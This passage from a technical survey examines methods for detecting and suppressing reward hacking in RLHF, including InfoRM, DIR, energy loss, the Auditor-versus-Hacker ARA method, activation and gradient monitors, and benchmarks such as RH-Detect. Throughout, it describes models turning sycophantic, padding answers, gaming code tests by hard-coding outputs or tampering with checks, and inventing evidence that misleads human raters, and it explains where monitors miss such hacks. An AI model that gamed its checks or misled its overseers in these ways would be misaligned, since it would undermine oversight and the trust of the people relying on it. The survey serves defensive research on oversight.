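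MOP also stayed low in the runs with IBL, but this is weak evidence about hacking, because IBL penalises the same distance that MOP measures. The win rates are better evidence because they do not depend on the latent space.

### The claimed equivalence with pessimism

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* presents a proof that IBL is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning, which would give the penalty a theoretical basis. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the latent entries, θᵀs. As in AdvPO, the comparisons then confine the true weights θ to a region around the trained weights θ̂:

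(θ − θ̂)ᵀ A (θ − θ̂) ≤ B

The matrix A adds up, over all comparisons, the product of the latent difference between the two responses with itself. If both responses come independently from the starting model and latent vectors average zero, A is proportional to the starting model's covariance matrix Σ. Leaving out constant factors, the lowest reward that any weights in the region give a response is

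θ̂ᵀs − √B × √( sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s )

Measuring s from the mean m turns the last term into the IBL penalty.

InfoRM does not meet these conditions exactly. Its decoder is a small neural network, not a weighted sum. Anthropic collected the comparisons using answers from its own models, not from the starting models, which were trained on ShareGPT. Σ may therefore be small in directions where the comparisons contain little data, or large where they contain plenty. Two answers to the same prompt also share a topic, so their latent vectors are not independent.

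The proof also exchanges two operations that are not interchangeable. AdvPO looks for the one set of weights that is worst for the policy's average reward, while this proof finds the worst weights for each response and then averages the results. In general,

minimum over θ of the average reward ≥ average of each response's minimum over θ

The two sides are equal only if the same weights are worst for every response. In the earlier AdvPO example, different weights were worst for different responses, and the joint penalty was milder than the response-by-response one. IBL is therefore only a lower bound on the pessimistic objective. It corresponds to the response-by-response pessimism that Zhang, Ton and colleagues criticised as too cautious.

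IBL can still work as a penalty, and it is reasonable to maximise a lower bound. But the penalty does not protect against biased labels, because the labels do not affect it once the encoder is fixed. The same is true of the last-layer variance.

### Removing a named bias with DIR

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, object that general compression cannot guarantee the removal of a particular bias, because nothing in the objective refers to it. Their method, DIR (Debiasing via Information optimization for Reward models), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses mutual information to remove biases that the developer names in advance. It maximises

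I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ × I(preference; bias label)

where preference is the reward model's prediction and the bias label might record which response is longer. The bottleneck would keep length if it predicted the labels well enough. DIR penalises the reward model for using length however well it predicts them.

As before, the first term becomes the Bradley–Terry loss. For the second, Li and colleagues train a small classifier to guess the bias label from the difference between the two responses' internal representations. They then train the reward model to make the guesses useless. The estimate they minimise is

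average log-probability of the true bias label − average log-probability of a bias label taken from a random comparison

If the classifier always predicts 50%, the estimate is zero. If the longer response comes first half the time, and the classifier is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, the estimate is about 0.88 nats. The true mutual information would be 0.37 nats, so the estimate is an upper bound, and lowering it far enough also limits the bias. The bound is reliable only if the classifier is good, so training alternates between improving the classifier and improving the reward model.

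Li and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter reward model for three biases, including length bias. On RM-Bench, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward fell from 0.533 with ordinary training to 0.468 with their method, the lowest of the methods they compared. Most of the correlation remained, but some of it may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better.

The sycophancy test is closer to the familiar exploits that uncertainty estimates miss. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to one response in a share of the training comparisons, choosing the preferred response 70% of the time. They then measured accuracy on comparisons where the worse response contained the phrase. With the phrase in 80% of comparisons, an ordinary reward model was right 79.7% of the time and DIR 86.2%, with InfoRM in between. A fixed phrase is much easier to label than real flattery,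 which can take any form.

To test formatting bias, the team added training pairs in which bold text or a list won for no good reason. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, where 50% would be neutral. DIR reduced these rates to 51.2% and 52.0%. Accuracy rose on three parts of RewardBench but fell on the fourth, from 98.3% to 93.0%.

Removing several biases at once weakened the effect on each. With the phrase in 40% of comparisons, accuracy on the sycophancy test was 82.6% for an ordinary reward model and 88.6% when DIR targeted sycophancy alone. When DIR also targeted length, accuracy was 84.4%.

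DIR produces a less biased score but has no counterpart to MOP for detecting when a policy has started to exploit that score. A developer could build a crude alarm by scoring each checkpoint's responses with both DIR and an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. If the ordinary score kept rising while the DIR score stalled, the policy would probably be exploiting one of the listed biases. The alarm could miss a bias that isn't on the list, because exploiting it could raise both scores together.

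## Detectors that read internal activations

MOP requires a specially built reward model, but signs of hacking may also appear inside the models a developer already has. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers per token into another. These lists are called activations or hidden states. Some detectors read the policy's hidden states as it generates text, and others read the reward model's hidden states as it scores that text.

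### Energy loss in the policy's last layer

The simplest of these signals comes from the team behind InfoRM. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, define the energy of a hidden state as the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For a given layer,

energy loss = energy of the hidden state going in − energy of the hidden state coming out

If the last layer receives (3, −2, 1) and passes on (1, −2, 0.5), its energy loss is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5. A response's energy loss is the average over its tokens. The policy already computes these hidden states, so measuring energy loss takes almost no extra computation, which is why Wang and colleagues consider it especially suitable for continuous monitoring.

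Miao and colleagues trained four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO, on dialogue and on Reddit summaries. The last layer's energy loss rose gradually during training in every setting. For dialogue, GPT-4 labelled the hacked responses by the same criteria as in the InfoRM experiments. Hacked responses tended to have higher energy loss than normal responses from the same policy. This difference is better evidence for a detector than the rise during training, because KL divergence also rises. However, the paper shows the difference only as histograms, without an AUROC or an alarm threshold.

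GPT-4 could not reliably recognise hacked summaries, so the team used InfoRM's outliers as labels for the summarisation task. The results for that task therefore show mainly that energy loss and InfoRM agree. Two human annotators checked 200 cases for each task and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the dialogue cases and with InfoRM on 95% of the summaries. Overall agreement can be high even for a poor labeller if few of the cases are hacks.

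### Does energy loss measure attention to the prompt?

Miao and colleagues argue that high energy loss limits how much a response can depend on its prompt. They measure this dependence as the mutual information between the two, and their main theorem gives it an upper limit:

I(prompt; response) ≤ average of (energy loss + α)² / (2σ²) + log √(2πσ²)

Here σ is a positive constant, and α is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy. They conclude that raising the energy loss lowers the limit when the energy loss is below −α. Above −α, raising the energy loss raises the limit, and they leave open what happens in that range.

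−α is the average energy loss, so the mean of the squared term is the variance of energy loss across prompts. If training added 5 to the energy loss of every response, α would fall by 5 and the limit would stay the same. The theorem therefore does not explain why the rise in average energy loss found in the experiments should weaken the link to the prompt.

A second theorem gives an upper bound that depends only on the layer's output energy. This bound falls as the output energy falls, and the team found that a drop in output energy accounted for most of the rise in energy loss. But the proof first derives a bound from the variance of the energy, and the average level enters only in the last step, which replaces the variance with the larger mean square.

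Both proofs also wrongly assume that a probability density is never above 1. They treat the layer's output as exactly determined by its input, which makes the density infinite at one point. The resulting upper bound can be impossible to satisfy. With σ = 0.1 and the same energy loss for every prompt, the first theorem would put mutual information below −1.4 nats, but mutual information is never negative.

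The experimental evidence for the link is better. It uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model:

dependence on the prompt = (perplexity without the prompt − perplexity with it) / perplexity without the prompt

A specific answer might have a perplexity of 20 without its prompt and 5 with it, which gives a dependence of 0.75. A stock refusal might have perplexities of 6 and 5, which gives a dependence of 0.17. In three language models, responses with very high energy loss depended less on their prompts.

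Energy loss therefore looks most promising for detecting boilerplate that could follow almost any prompt. Flattery may be harder to detect this way, because a reply that endorses the user's particular opinion depends heavily on the prompt.

### Energy loss as a penalty

The team also built a penalty from the signal, called EPPO (energy loss-aware PPO). For each prompt, it compares the policy's energy loss with the starting model's:

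reward − η × |policy's energy loss − starting model's energy loss|

The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the EPPO policy's response and how often it preferred the other policy's, with Llama3-8B as the language model. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| EPPO against | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 76% / 7% | 78% / 10% | 68% / 12% | 66% / 13% |
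| PPO with KL penalty | 59% / 11% | 46% / 21% | 51% / 20% | 57% / 18% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 59% / 10% | 64% / 12% | 49% / 21% | 40% / 24% |
| InfoRM | 40% / 21% | 48% / 20% | 39% / 25% | 38% / 25% |

Human judges gave a similar result on AlpacaFarm, preferring EPPO to the KL penalty by 49% to 19%. The advantage was smaller with Mistral-7B on harmlessness prompts, where EPPO won 36% of comparisons against the KL penalty and lost 34%.

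These results support using energy loss as a penalty, but they don't show how well it would work as a detector. Energy loss also rises early in training, while the policy is still improving, so a developer would need to know how much of a rise is normal. Miao and colleagues did not test whether it identifies hacked responses better than KL divergence or response length does.

### Hidden-state similarity

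The policy's hidden states also carry information about preferences. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that two responses had more similar hidden states when they shared a preference label (preferred or rejected) than when their labels differed. The gap widened in deeper layers. Pairs with similar hidden states also tended to have similar reward scores.

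That last finding makes the signal less useful for detecting reward hacking, because a hacked response and a good one can have the same high proxy reward. The researchers instead use the hidden states to improve the reward model, feeding them into its scoring layer and updating that layer during training without new human labels. On held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. But the updates treat the highest-scoring response in each group as the preferred one, so they could reinforce an existing bias.

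### Training an auditor against a hacker

Researchers noticed the energy-loss and hidden-state-similarity signals in ordinary training runs. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), a method from Beigi and colleagues, instead trains a classifier on deliberate hacks. One language model, the Hacker, learns to score highly on a frozen reward model. A classifier, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good responses, and the Hacker earns extra reward for fooling the Auditor.

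The Auditor is a small network of 25 to 50 million parameters that outputs the probability that a response is genuine. Its input is the embedding, the 4,096 activations from which the reward model computes its score, rather than the text. The embedding can reveal more than the score because two responses can get the same score for different reasons.

The examples of genuine responses are preferred answers from the comparison data, checked against a separate measure for each task. Finding examples of exploits is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. ARA selects them with a score made of two parts:

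exploit score = (1 − C) × G

G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 5, G is 1. C is the cosine of the angle between two lines in activation space, one running from the rejected answer to the preferred answer and the other from the rejected answer to the Hacker's response. In this example, a C of 0.9, which means the lines point in much the same direction, gives an exploit score of 0.1, while a C of 0.2 gives 0.8.

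This selection could leave out hacks that come from biased labels. If the labellers preferred an answer because it was flattering, the line to the preferred answer points towards flattery, and a more flattering response gets a low exploit score. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures aligned with the preference direction, or caused by defects in the preference data, may need other methods.

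The Auditor learned to measure more than direction, though. In one test, the researchers chose genuine responses that pointed away from the preferred answer and exploits that pointed towards it. The Auditor's average AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, while that of a detector using direction alone fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

Once trained, the Auditor scales down suspicious rewards while a new policy trains:

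reward used in training = proxy reward × (probability of being genuine)^γ

With γ = 2, a response with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4%. The rule makes sense only for positive rewards, because it would raise the reward of a suspicious response with a probability of 0.2 from −2 to −0.08.

### How well the Auditor detects exploits

The Auditor's AUROC was 0.82 for sycophancy, 0.79 for length bias and 0.84 for code gaming, in which a model passes programming tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or tampering with the checks. An AUROC of 0.82 means that the Auditor scores a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine response 82% of the time.

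Another test used 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high proxy rewards. The reward model scored the two groups almost equally, averaging 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave them average scores of 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor's scores were further apart, at 0.89 and 0.21.

Beigi and colleagues also report error rates that look too low for the reported AUROC. For sycophancy, the Auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 8.6% of exploits. Given one random genuine response and one random exploit, the chance that it judged both correctly is therefore 0.932 × 0.914, or 85%. It must have ranked the exploit as more suspicious in all those pairs, so the AUROC must be at least 0.85, but the reported value is 0.82. The same calculation gives at least 0.89 for both length bias and code gaming, against reported values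 of 0.79 and 0.84 respectively.

The error rates and the AUROC cannot both come from testing the same Auditor on the same responses. The error rates cover only high-reward responses, so the AUROC probably comes from a broader and harder test set. The AUROC is the safer figure to quote.

Another reason for caution is that the Auditor could do well partly by recognising where a response came from. The 500 genuine responses came from the same pool of preferred answers as the Auditor's training examples, while the exploits came from optimised policies. A stricter test would use good and bad responses from a single policy.

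The Auditor could also flag checkpoints for reward hacking. During training, a growing share of the policy's responses had both a high reward and activations on the exploit side of the Auditor's boundary. The share reached 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length bias and 42% for code gaming.

### Transfer between kinds of hack

An Auditor trained on one kind of hack did not always recognise another. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77, nearly as high as for an Auditor trained on the hack it was tested on. When code gaming was one of the two hacks, the AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.62, not much better than guessing. A developer would therefore need examples of code gaming to detect it, and the Auditor might also miss a new kind of hack.

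The hacks themselves spread more easily. A Hacker trained only on code gaming became more sycophantic, with its rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy was poor at detecting code gaming, with an AUROC of 0.58, but using it to scale rewards still lowered the rate of code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%. A KL penalty lowered the rate by a similar amount with Llama-2-7B, from 60.8% to 47.9%. Scaling down rewards may therefore help partly by weakening optimisation in general, so a fall in hacking doesn't prove that the detector is accurate.

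### The main comparison

Beigi and colleagues compared ARA with most of the defences described so far on three language models. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy rate measures how often the model gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees. The researchers used GPT-4 to judge which programs gamed the tests. The last column gives the share of programs that passed held-out tests on the first attempt.

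| Training method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Code gaming | Programs passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Plain PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Reward-model ensemble (mean) | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
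| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The older defences reduced sycophancy but lost much of the gain in helpfulness. InfoRM had the lowest sycophancy rate of the three and also the lowest helpfulness. ARA brought sycophancy close to the starting model's level while keeping nearly all of plain PPO's helpfulness. With ARA, code gaming was still almost five times as common as in the starting model. The ranking was similar for the other two language models.

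Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses separates the effect of these examples from the effect of the Auditor. The examples alone lowered sycophancy to 43.1%. Using the Auditor throughout training lowered sycophancy by a further 6.7 points and code gaming by a further 13.9 points.

This is the broadest direct test of these defences, but it compares trained policies rather than detectors. It used the ensemble's average reward but not its spread, and InfoRM's reward without MOP. The table therefore cannot show whether the Auditor identifies hacked responses better than ensemble disagreement or latent distance would.

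### Why disagreement missed these exploits

Adv-RM is the baseline that relies most directly on disagreement between reward models. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores low. They then added about 1,000 of these responses to the comparison data as rejected answers and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

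The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the high-scoring responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. Training against the repaired reward models could run for three times as many steps before hacking appeared.

Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold reward. It was −0.05, practically zero, on the starting model's ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the attacking policy. Disagreement can therefore help identify very strange responses, but it is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary ones. Because the attack was designed to find responses on which the models disagree, the −0.70 correlation does not show how often reinforcement learning produces hacks of that kind.

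Adv-RM gives its attacking policy little reward for a response that fools both reward models, so training does little to steer the policy toward such responses. Beigi and colleagues say this is why ARA's sycophancy rate was 11.2 points lower than Adv-RM's and its code-gaming rate 18.0 points lower. They argue that these exploits resemble the training data, from which both reward models learned the same biases, so they make the same scoring error. This fits the earlier result that no statistic can recover a shared error from the ensemble members' scores alone. The comparison is only indirect evidence for their explanation, however, because they do not report how much the reward models disagreed about the exploits.

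The Auditor avoids the problem by using outside information. It gets genuine examples using separate measures of quality, and exploits from a Hacker trained to produce them. Its advantage may therefore come as much from better examples as from reading activations.

ARA needs access to the reward model's activations, and the reward model has to stay frozen. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons would change those activations, so the developer would probably have to retrain the Auditor too. Training took about 72 hours on eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each. Beigi and colleagues proposed ARA and ran the baselines it beat, so a comparison by another group would be more convincing.

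### Activation monitors for coding hacks

Most newer studies use the policy's activations to detect reward hacking in programming or maths tasks, where the reward comes from an automatic check instead of a learned reward model. The labels for reward hacking are often clearer in these tasks, but the results may not apply to padding or flattery.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart, then tested it on versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Measured against GPT-4o's judgements, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed hacks and false alarms, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for versions trained on at least some hacks. These models learned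 to hack by imitating examples, so the test does not show whether the classifier would detect hacks that a policy discovers through reinforcement learning.

Gradients may be a better internal signal than activations. A gradient describes how the model's weights would have to change to make a response more likely. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) planted the correct answer in the prompts of maths problems and counted a response as hacked if it was right with the true hint but wrong with a false one. Grouping responses by gradient identified these hacks better at most training steps than grouping them by hidden states, and better than a linear classifier trained on the hidden states.

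A monitor would be most useful if it were ready before the policy began to hack. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for early signs of hacking in a 14-billion-parameter coding model. At each checkpoint, they asked the model whether a given program solved the task, whether it would pass the tests, and how the tests could be exploited. The model became better at identifying flaws in the tests before it began to exploit them often, and this improvement predicted later hacking. The researchers could also detect this ability from the model's activations.

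Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained a monitor on the activations of GPT-OSS-20B while that model still hardly ever cheated. To get the activations, they ran the model on examples of honest programming and of cheating written by another language model, including some in which an exploit was considered and rejected. They then applied the monitor, unchanged, to a version of GPT-OSS-20B that had learned to cheat through 360 steps of reinforcement learning.

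Across 553 responses, the monitor flagged every hacked one and 14 that were not hacked. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, so flagging them was not entirely mistaken. The AUROC for individual tokens was 0.995, excluding ambiguous passages, such as those where the model only considers cheating.

This is a strong result for a monitor built without data from the later model. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu knew the flaws in the tests, so they were able to have examples written for each one. The model also cheated explicitly, often working out the exploit in its reasoning before using it. A chatbot that slowly learns to write longer answers may never form such a plan, so this kind of monitor might have much less to detect.

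## What the reported detection results rest on

A detector's error rate is measured against labels that mark which responses were hacked. In the experiments so far, those labels came from a larger reward model, GPT-4 with a list of criteria, the researchers who had planted the exploit, or human raters. Each of these sources misses some kinds of hack, and a detector that misses the same kinds will look more accurate than it is.

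### Gold reward models

Gold reward models make labels cheap, but how far to trust them depends on where they came from.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model also labels the comparisons that train the proxy, so its scores are correct by definition. If it scores padded answers higher, padding counts as quality, and a proxy that rewards padding is correct. The labels therefore cannot be biased, and the only hacks left to find are those that arise because the proxy had too little data or capacity. The same limit applies to the experiments of Coste and colleagues and Yang and colleagues.

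Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained their judge on the same human comparisons as the proxies, so the judge learns the labellers' biases too. Suppose a policy writes 100 hacked responses, 60 strange and 40 padded, and the judge gives the strange ones low scores and the padded ones high scores. A detector based on disagreement flags 54 of the strange responses and 4 of the padded ones. Measured against the judge, its recall (the share of hacks it catches) is 54 out of 60, or 90%, and the four padded responses it correctly flagged count as false alarms. Its true recall is 58 out of 100, or 58%.

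### GPT-4 as the judge

The hacking labels in the InfoRM experiments came from a single GPT-4 prompt, which *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reproduces in an appendix. The prompt lists three criteria: redundancy, where a response "severely repeats similar sentences and expresses the same content"; over-cautiousness, where it refuses a harmless question because of exaggerated safety worries; and deviation, where it "extensively deviates from addressing the query". GPT-4 answers yes, no or invalid.

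GPT-4 was given only the question and the response, not the proxy reward, so its labels could not show whether the reward model had scored the response too high. It would label a repetitive answer as hacked even if the reward was low, but not a well-written answer that flattered the user and got a top score. The labels therefore mark three kinds of bad answer, some of which the starting model also writes. A stricter label would apply only when the policy's answer has a higher proxy reward than the starting model's answer to the same question, but an independent judge prefers the starting model's answer.

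The published examples are easy to spot. In one, the policy describes three unusual Christmas traditions and then repeats good wishes at length. In another, it recommends soil for a cactus, wishes the reader luck, and then starts explaining how to move a succulent outdoors. Both responses continue well after answering the prompt, so a word count might have flagged them. The paper does not report whether Mahalanobis distance identifies the labelled responses any better than length does.

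### Planted exploits

Researchers who plant an exploit know exactly which responses use it. The fixed phrase "Yes, you are right." and the false hints in maths problems, both described earlier, are planted exploits. But reinforcement learning may find different kinds of exploits from the ones researchers plant.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a method that detects a planted exploit also works when nothing was planted. The method was a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. In earlier work, a probe had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a "sleeper agent", a model fine-tuned to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe with many settings and reported the best result. Their probe also worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than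 guessing on incorrect programs from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

Besides having a planted flaw, the sleeper agent has to register its trigger to respond to it, so its activations contain a signal that a probe can detect. A model that writes a wrong program because it could not solve the problem may have no internal sign of the error. Because of this difference, the experiment does not prove that activations are useless for finding natural hacks, but it is a good reason not to assume that a near-perfect score on a planted exploit will transfer to them. The same doubt applies to Beigi and colleagues' Auditor, which learned from a model trained to produce exploits.

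### Human ratings

Wen and colleagues tested how reliable human ratings are as a standard for RLHF, using two tasks where the right answer was known independently. In one, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story was correct, after reading a model's argument for one of them. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

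The models were trained with PPO on three rewards. Two were reward models for the story questions, one specific to the task and one trained on general chat preferences. The third, for programs, was passing the problem's two simplest tests. After training, the share of outputs that raters accepted rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively, but correctness hardly improved. The table shows how often the raters were wrong overall, and how often they accepted an incorrect output on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

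| Task and reward | Rater errors, before | Rater errors, after | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, the raters were less accurate than a coin toss after the model was trained. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One program written by a trained model passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program, but it passed every test that the rater wrote.

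Checking the reward against human ratings would not have revealed the problem. The programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters. Actual correctness correlated less strongly with the verdicts, at 0.49.

The training set-up has serious faults, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code for their ICLR blog-track post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and found that it cut the stories, which average about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as no longer answerable from the shortened text. The reward models received no story. The policy usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not check it, so persuasion was the main thing left for the policy to learn.

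Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with full stories and a newer language model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore also depended on the older language model or other details. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human approval can teach models to mislead people.

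This criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but the raters' errors are still informative. People accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers to the story questions, whatever caused those answers. A test that relies on human labels should give raters more time and include some items with known answers to measure the raters' error rate.

### Circular validation in InfoRM

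Much of the evidence for MOP, the share of outliers in InfoRM's latent space, consists of MOP curves shown beside plots of that space. The plots show more outliers where MOP is higher, but this is true by definition. A developer needs to know what fraction of the outliers are hacks (precision) and what fraction of the hacks are outliers (recall).

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* does not report precision, recall or AUROC for MOP in its main text or Appendices A to L. The researchers could have calculated them, because they had GPT-4's labels and the Mahalanobis distances for the same responses, from four language models on fifteen datasets. They plotted the two together as histograms, which show that the labelled responses tend to lie farther out, but readers cannot work out the error rates from the plots.

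The researchers also used InfoRM's latent space to evaluate rival methods. One appendix compares InfoRM with reward-model ensembles and with a method that averages the weights of several reward models. Citing "budget constraints", the researchers looked only at where each policy's responses fell in that latent space, and treated outliers as hacks. If a rival policy had learned a helpful new style, its responses could also be outliers and be counted as hacks.

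The researchers also used MOP to choose γ, the strength of the IBL penalty. They found that MOP was high when γ was below 0.1 and low when it was 0.1 or above. Since IBL penalises the same distance that MOP measures, this confirms that the penalty reduces that distance as designed, but not that hacking stopped at 0.1.

The researchers respond that gold scores were unavailable in these experiments and that two other findings support the same conclusion. Win rates fell late in training as MOP rose, and GPT-4 found fewer hacked responses from policies trained with InfoRM, and fewer still with IBL. Both measures use only the text of the responses, so they avoid the circularity and are good evidence that MOP rises in runs that go obviously wrong.

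The labels and the win rates are not independent, because GPT-4 supplied both. Both could therefore miss a hack that appealed to GPT-4. Two curves that change late in training can also easily look related. The team's 2024 simulations had a gold reward model, and plotting MOP against the gold score in similar runs would take few resources and provide a check that does not involve GPT-4.

### When most alarms are false

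Even a detector with known error rates can be disappointing in use, because most of the responses it checks may be honest. The Auditor's error rates for sycophancy, given in the previous section, were 6.8% false positives and 8.6% misses. Suppose that it checks 10,000 responses, of which 2%, or 200, are hacked:

hacked responses flagged = 200 × 0.914 ≈ 183

honest responses flagged = 9,800 × 0.068 ≈ 666

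Only 183 of the 849 alarms are right, or about 21%. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of hacked responses.

| Share of responses hacked | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 10% | 60% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 6% |

The first row corresponds to the Auditor's test, in which half of the responses were exploits. AUROC does not reveal the problem because it does not depend on how common hacks are. For 90% of alarms to be right when 2% of responses are hacked, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 6.8% to about 0.2%, with no increase in missed hacks.

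Discarding every flagged response during training will therefore remove more than three good responses for each hack. That may be tolerable when generating responses takes little compute, but false positives are unlikely to be random. If the detector tends to flag unusual answers, the policy will train on fewer of the good unusual ones, a drawback that pessimistic rewards share.

### An alarm for the whole run

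A developer who only wants to know whether a run has started to go wrong doesn't need every alarm to be right. With the same error rates, 2,000 honest responses would produce about 136 alarms, with a standard deviation of 11. If 2% of the responses were hacked, the expected number would be 170. That is three standard deviations higher, so the rise would be hard to attribute to chance, though the developer still couldn't tell which responses were hacked.

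The calculation assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 6.8%. If the policy learned a harmless new style that raised the rate to 8.5%, the detector would also produce 170 alarms, even with no hacks. Reading a random sample of 100 alarms from each checkpoint would help distinguish the two cases. About 21 of the 100 would be genuine if 2% of responses were hacked, and none would be if only the style had changed.

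Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. If an alarm goes off whenever the count is two standard deviations too high, a healthy run with 50 independent checks has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the chance is about 7%.

### What a fair test needs

The threshold has to be fixed before the test runs begin, because someone who already knows when quality fell can nearly always find a threshold that would have detected the drop. MOP applies a fixed threshold to each response, but a stopping rule also needs a fixed MOP value at which training ends.

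The test should include kinds of exploit that were not used to build the detector. A test on held-out examples of a known exploit is much easier to pass. For example, the Auditor did little better than guessing on code gaming when trained only on sycophancy.

The most informative control for the signals in the earlier sections would be benign drift, where the policy changes a great deal and improves, for example by learning an expert's format for medical advice from trustworthy feedback. KL divergence, ensemble disagreement and MOP all respond to change, and every run that goes wrong involves change, so a fair test would also include runs with benign drift. If a detector flags these runs as often as hacked ones, it is detecting only that the policy has changed.

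The timing of an alarm also matters. An alarm 50 steps before quality starts to fall lets the developer stop in time, and one 50 steps after is still useful if there is an earlier checkpoint to go back to. An alarm can also come so early that stopping there loses most of the improvement training would have brought. Researchers could cover all these cases by measuring the quality lost by stopping at the alarm instead of at the peak, and comparing it with the loss from stopping at a fixed step or a fixed KL divergence.

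### RH-Detect

Two studies from 2026 meet some of these requirements. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined parts of eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries. Its main test used 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. Six language models, none trained for the task, read each transcript and estimated the probability that it contained reward hacking.

The pooled AUROC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. At a common threshold of 50%, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% of the clean responses, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged the fewest, at 2.2%. About half of the test responses were hacks, so Gemini's accuracy of 93.4% implies that it detected about 89% of them. With the same error rates, if only 2% of responses were hacks, fewer than half of the responses Gemini flagged would be hacks.

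The labels come from several kinds of ground truth.

| How the dataset verified its labels | Responses in the test |
|---|---|
| Review by people | 936 |
| A language model as judge | 2,146 |
| A fixed rule | 334 |
| No verification | 1,605 |

In the last group, the label depends on how the dataset's creators prompted the model. About 85% of responses come from datasets built by prompting models to hack, so the benchmark mostly measures detection of deliberate exploits. It includes padding as part of a broader category, style gaming, which the four strongest models with complete results classified with 91% to 95% accuracy. Sycophancy appears only in a separate multiple-choice section, which this test did not use.

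The same four models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long tool-use transcripts than on the rest. These transcripts also differ in length, subject and type of hack, so the cause is unclear.

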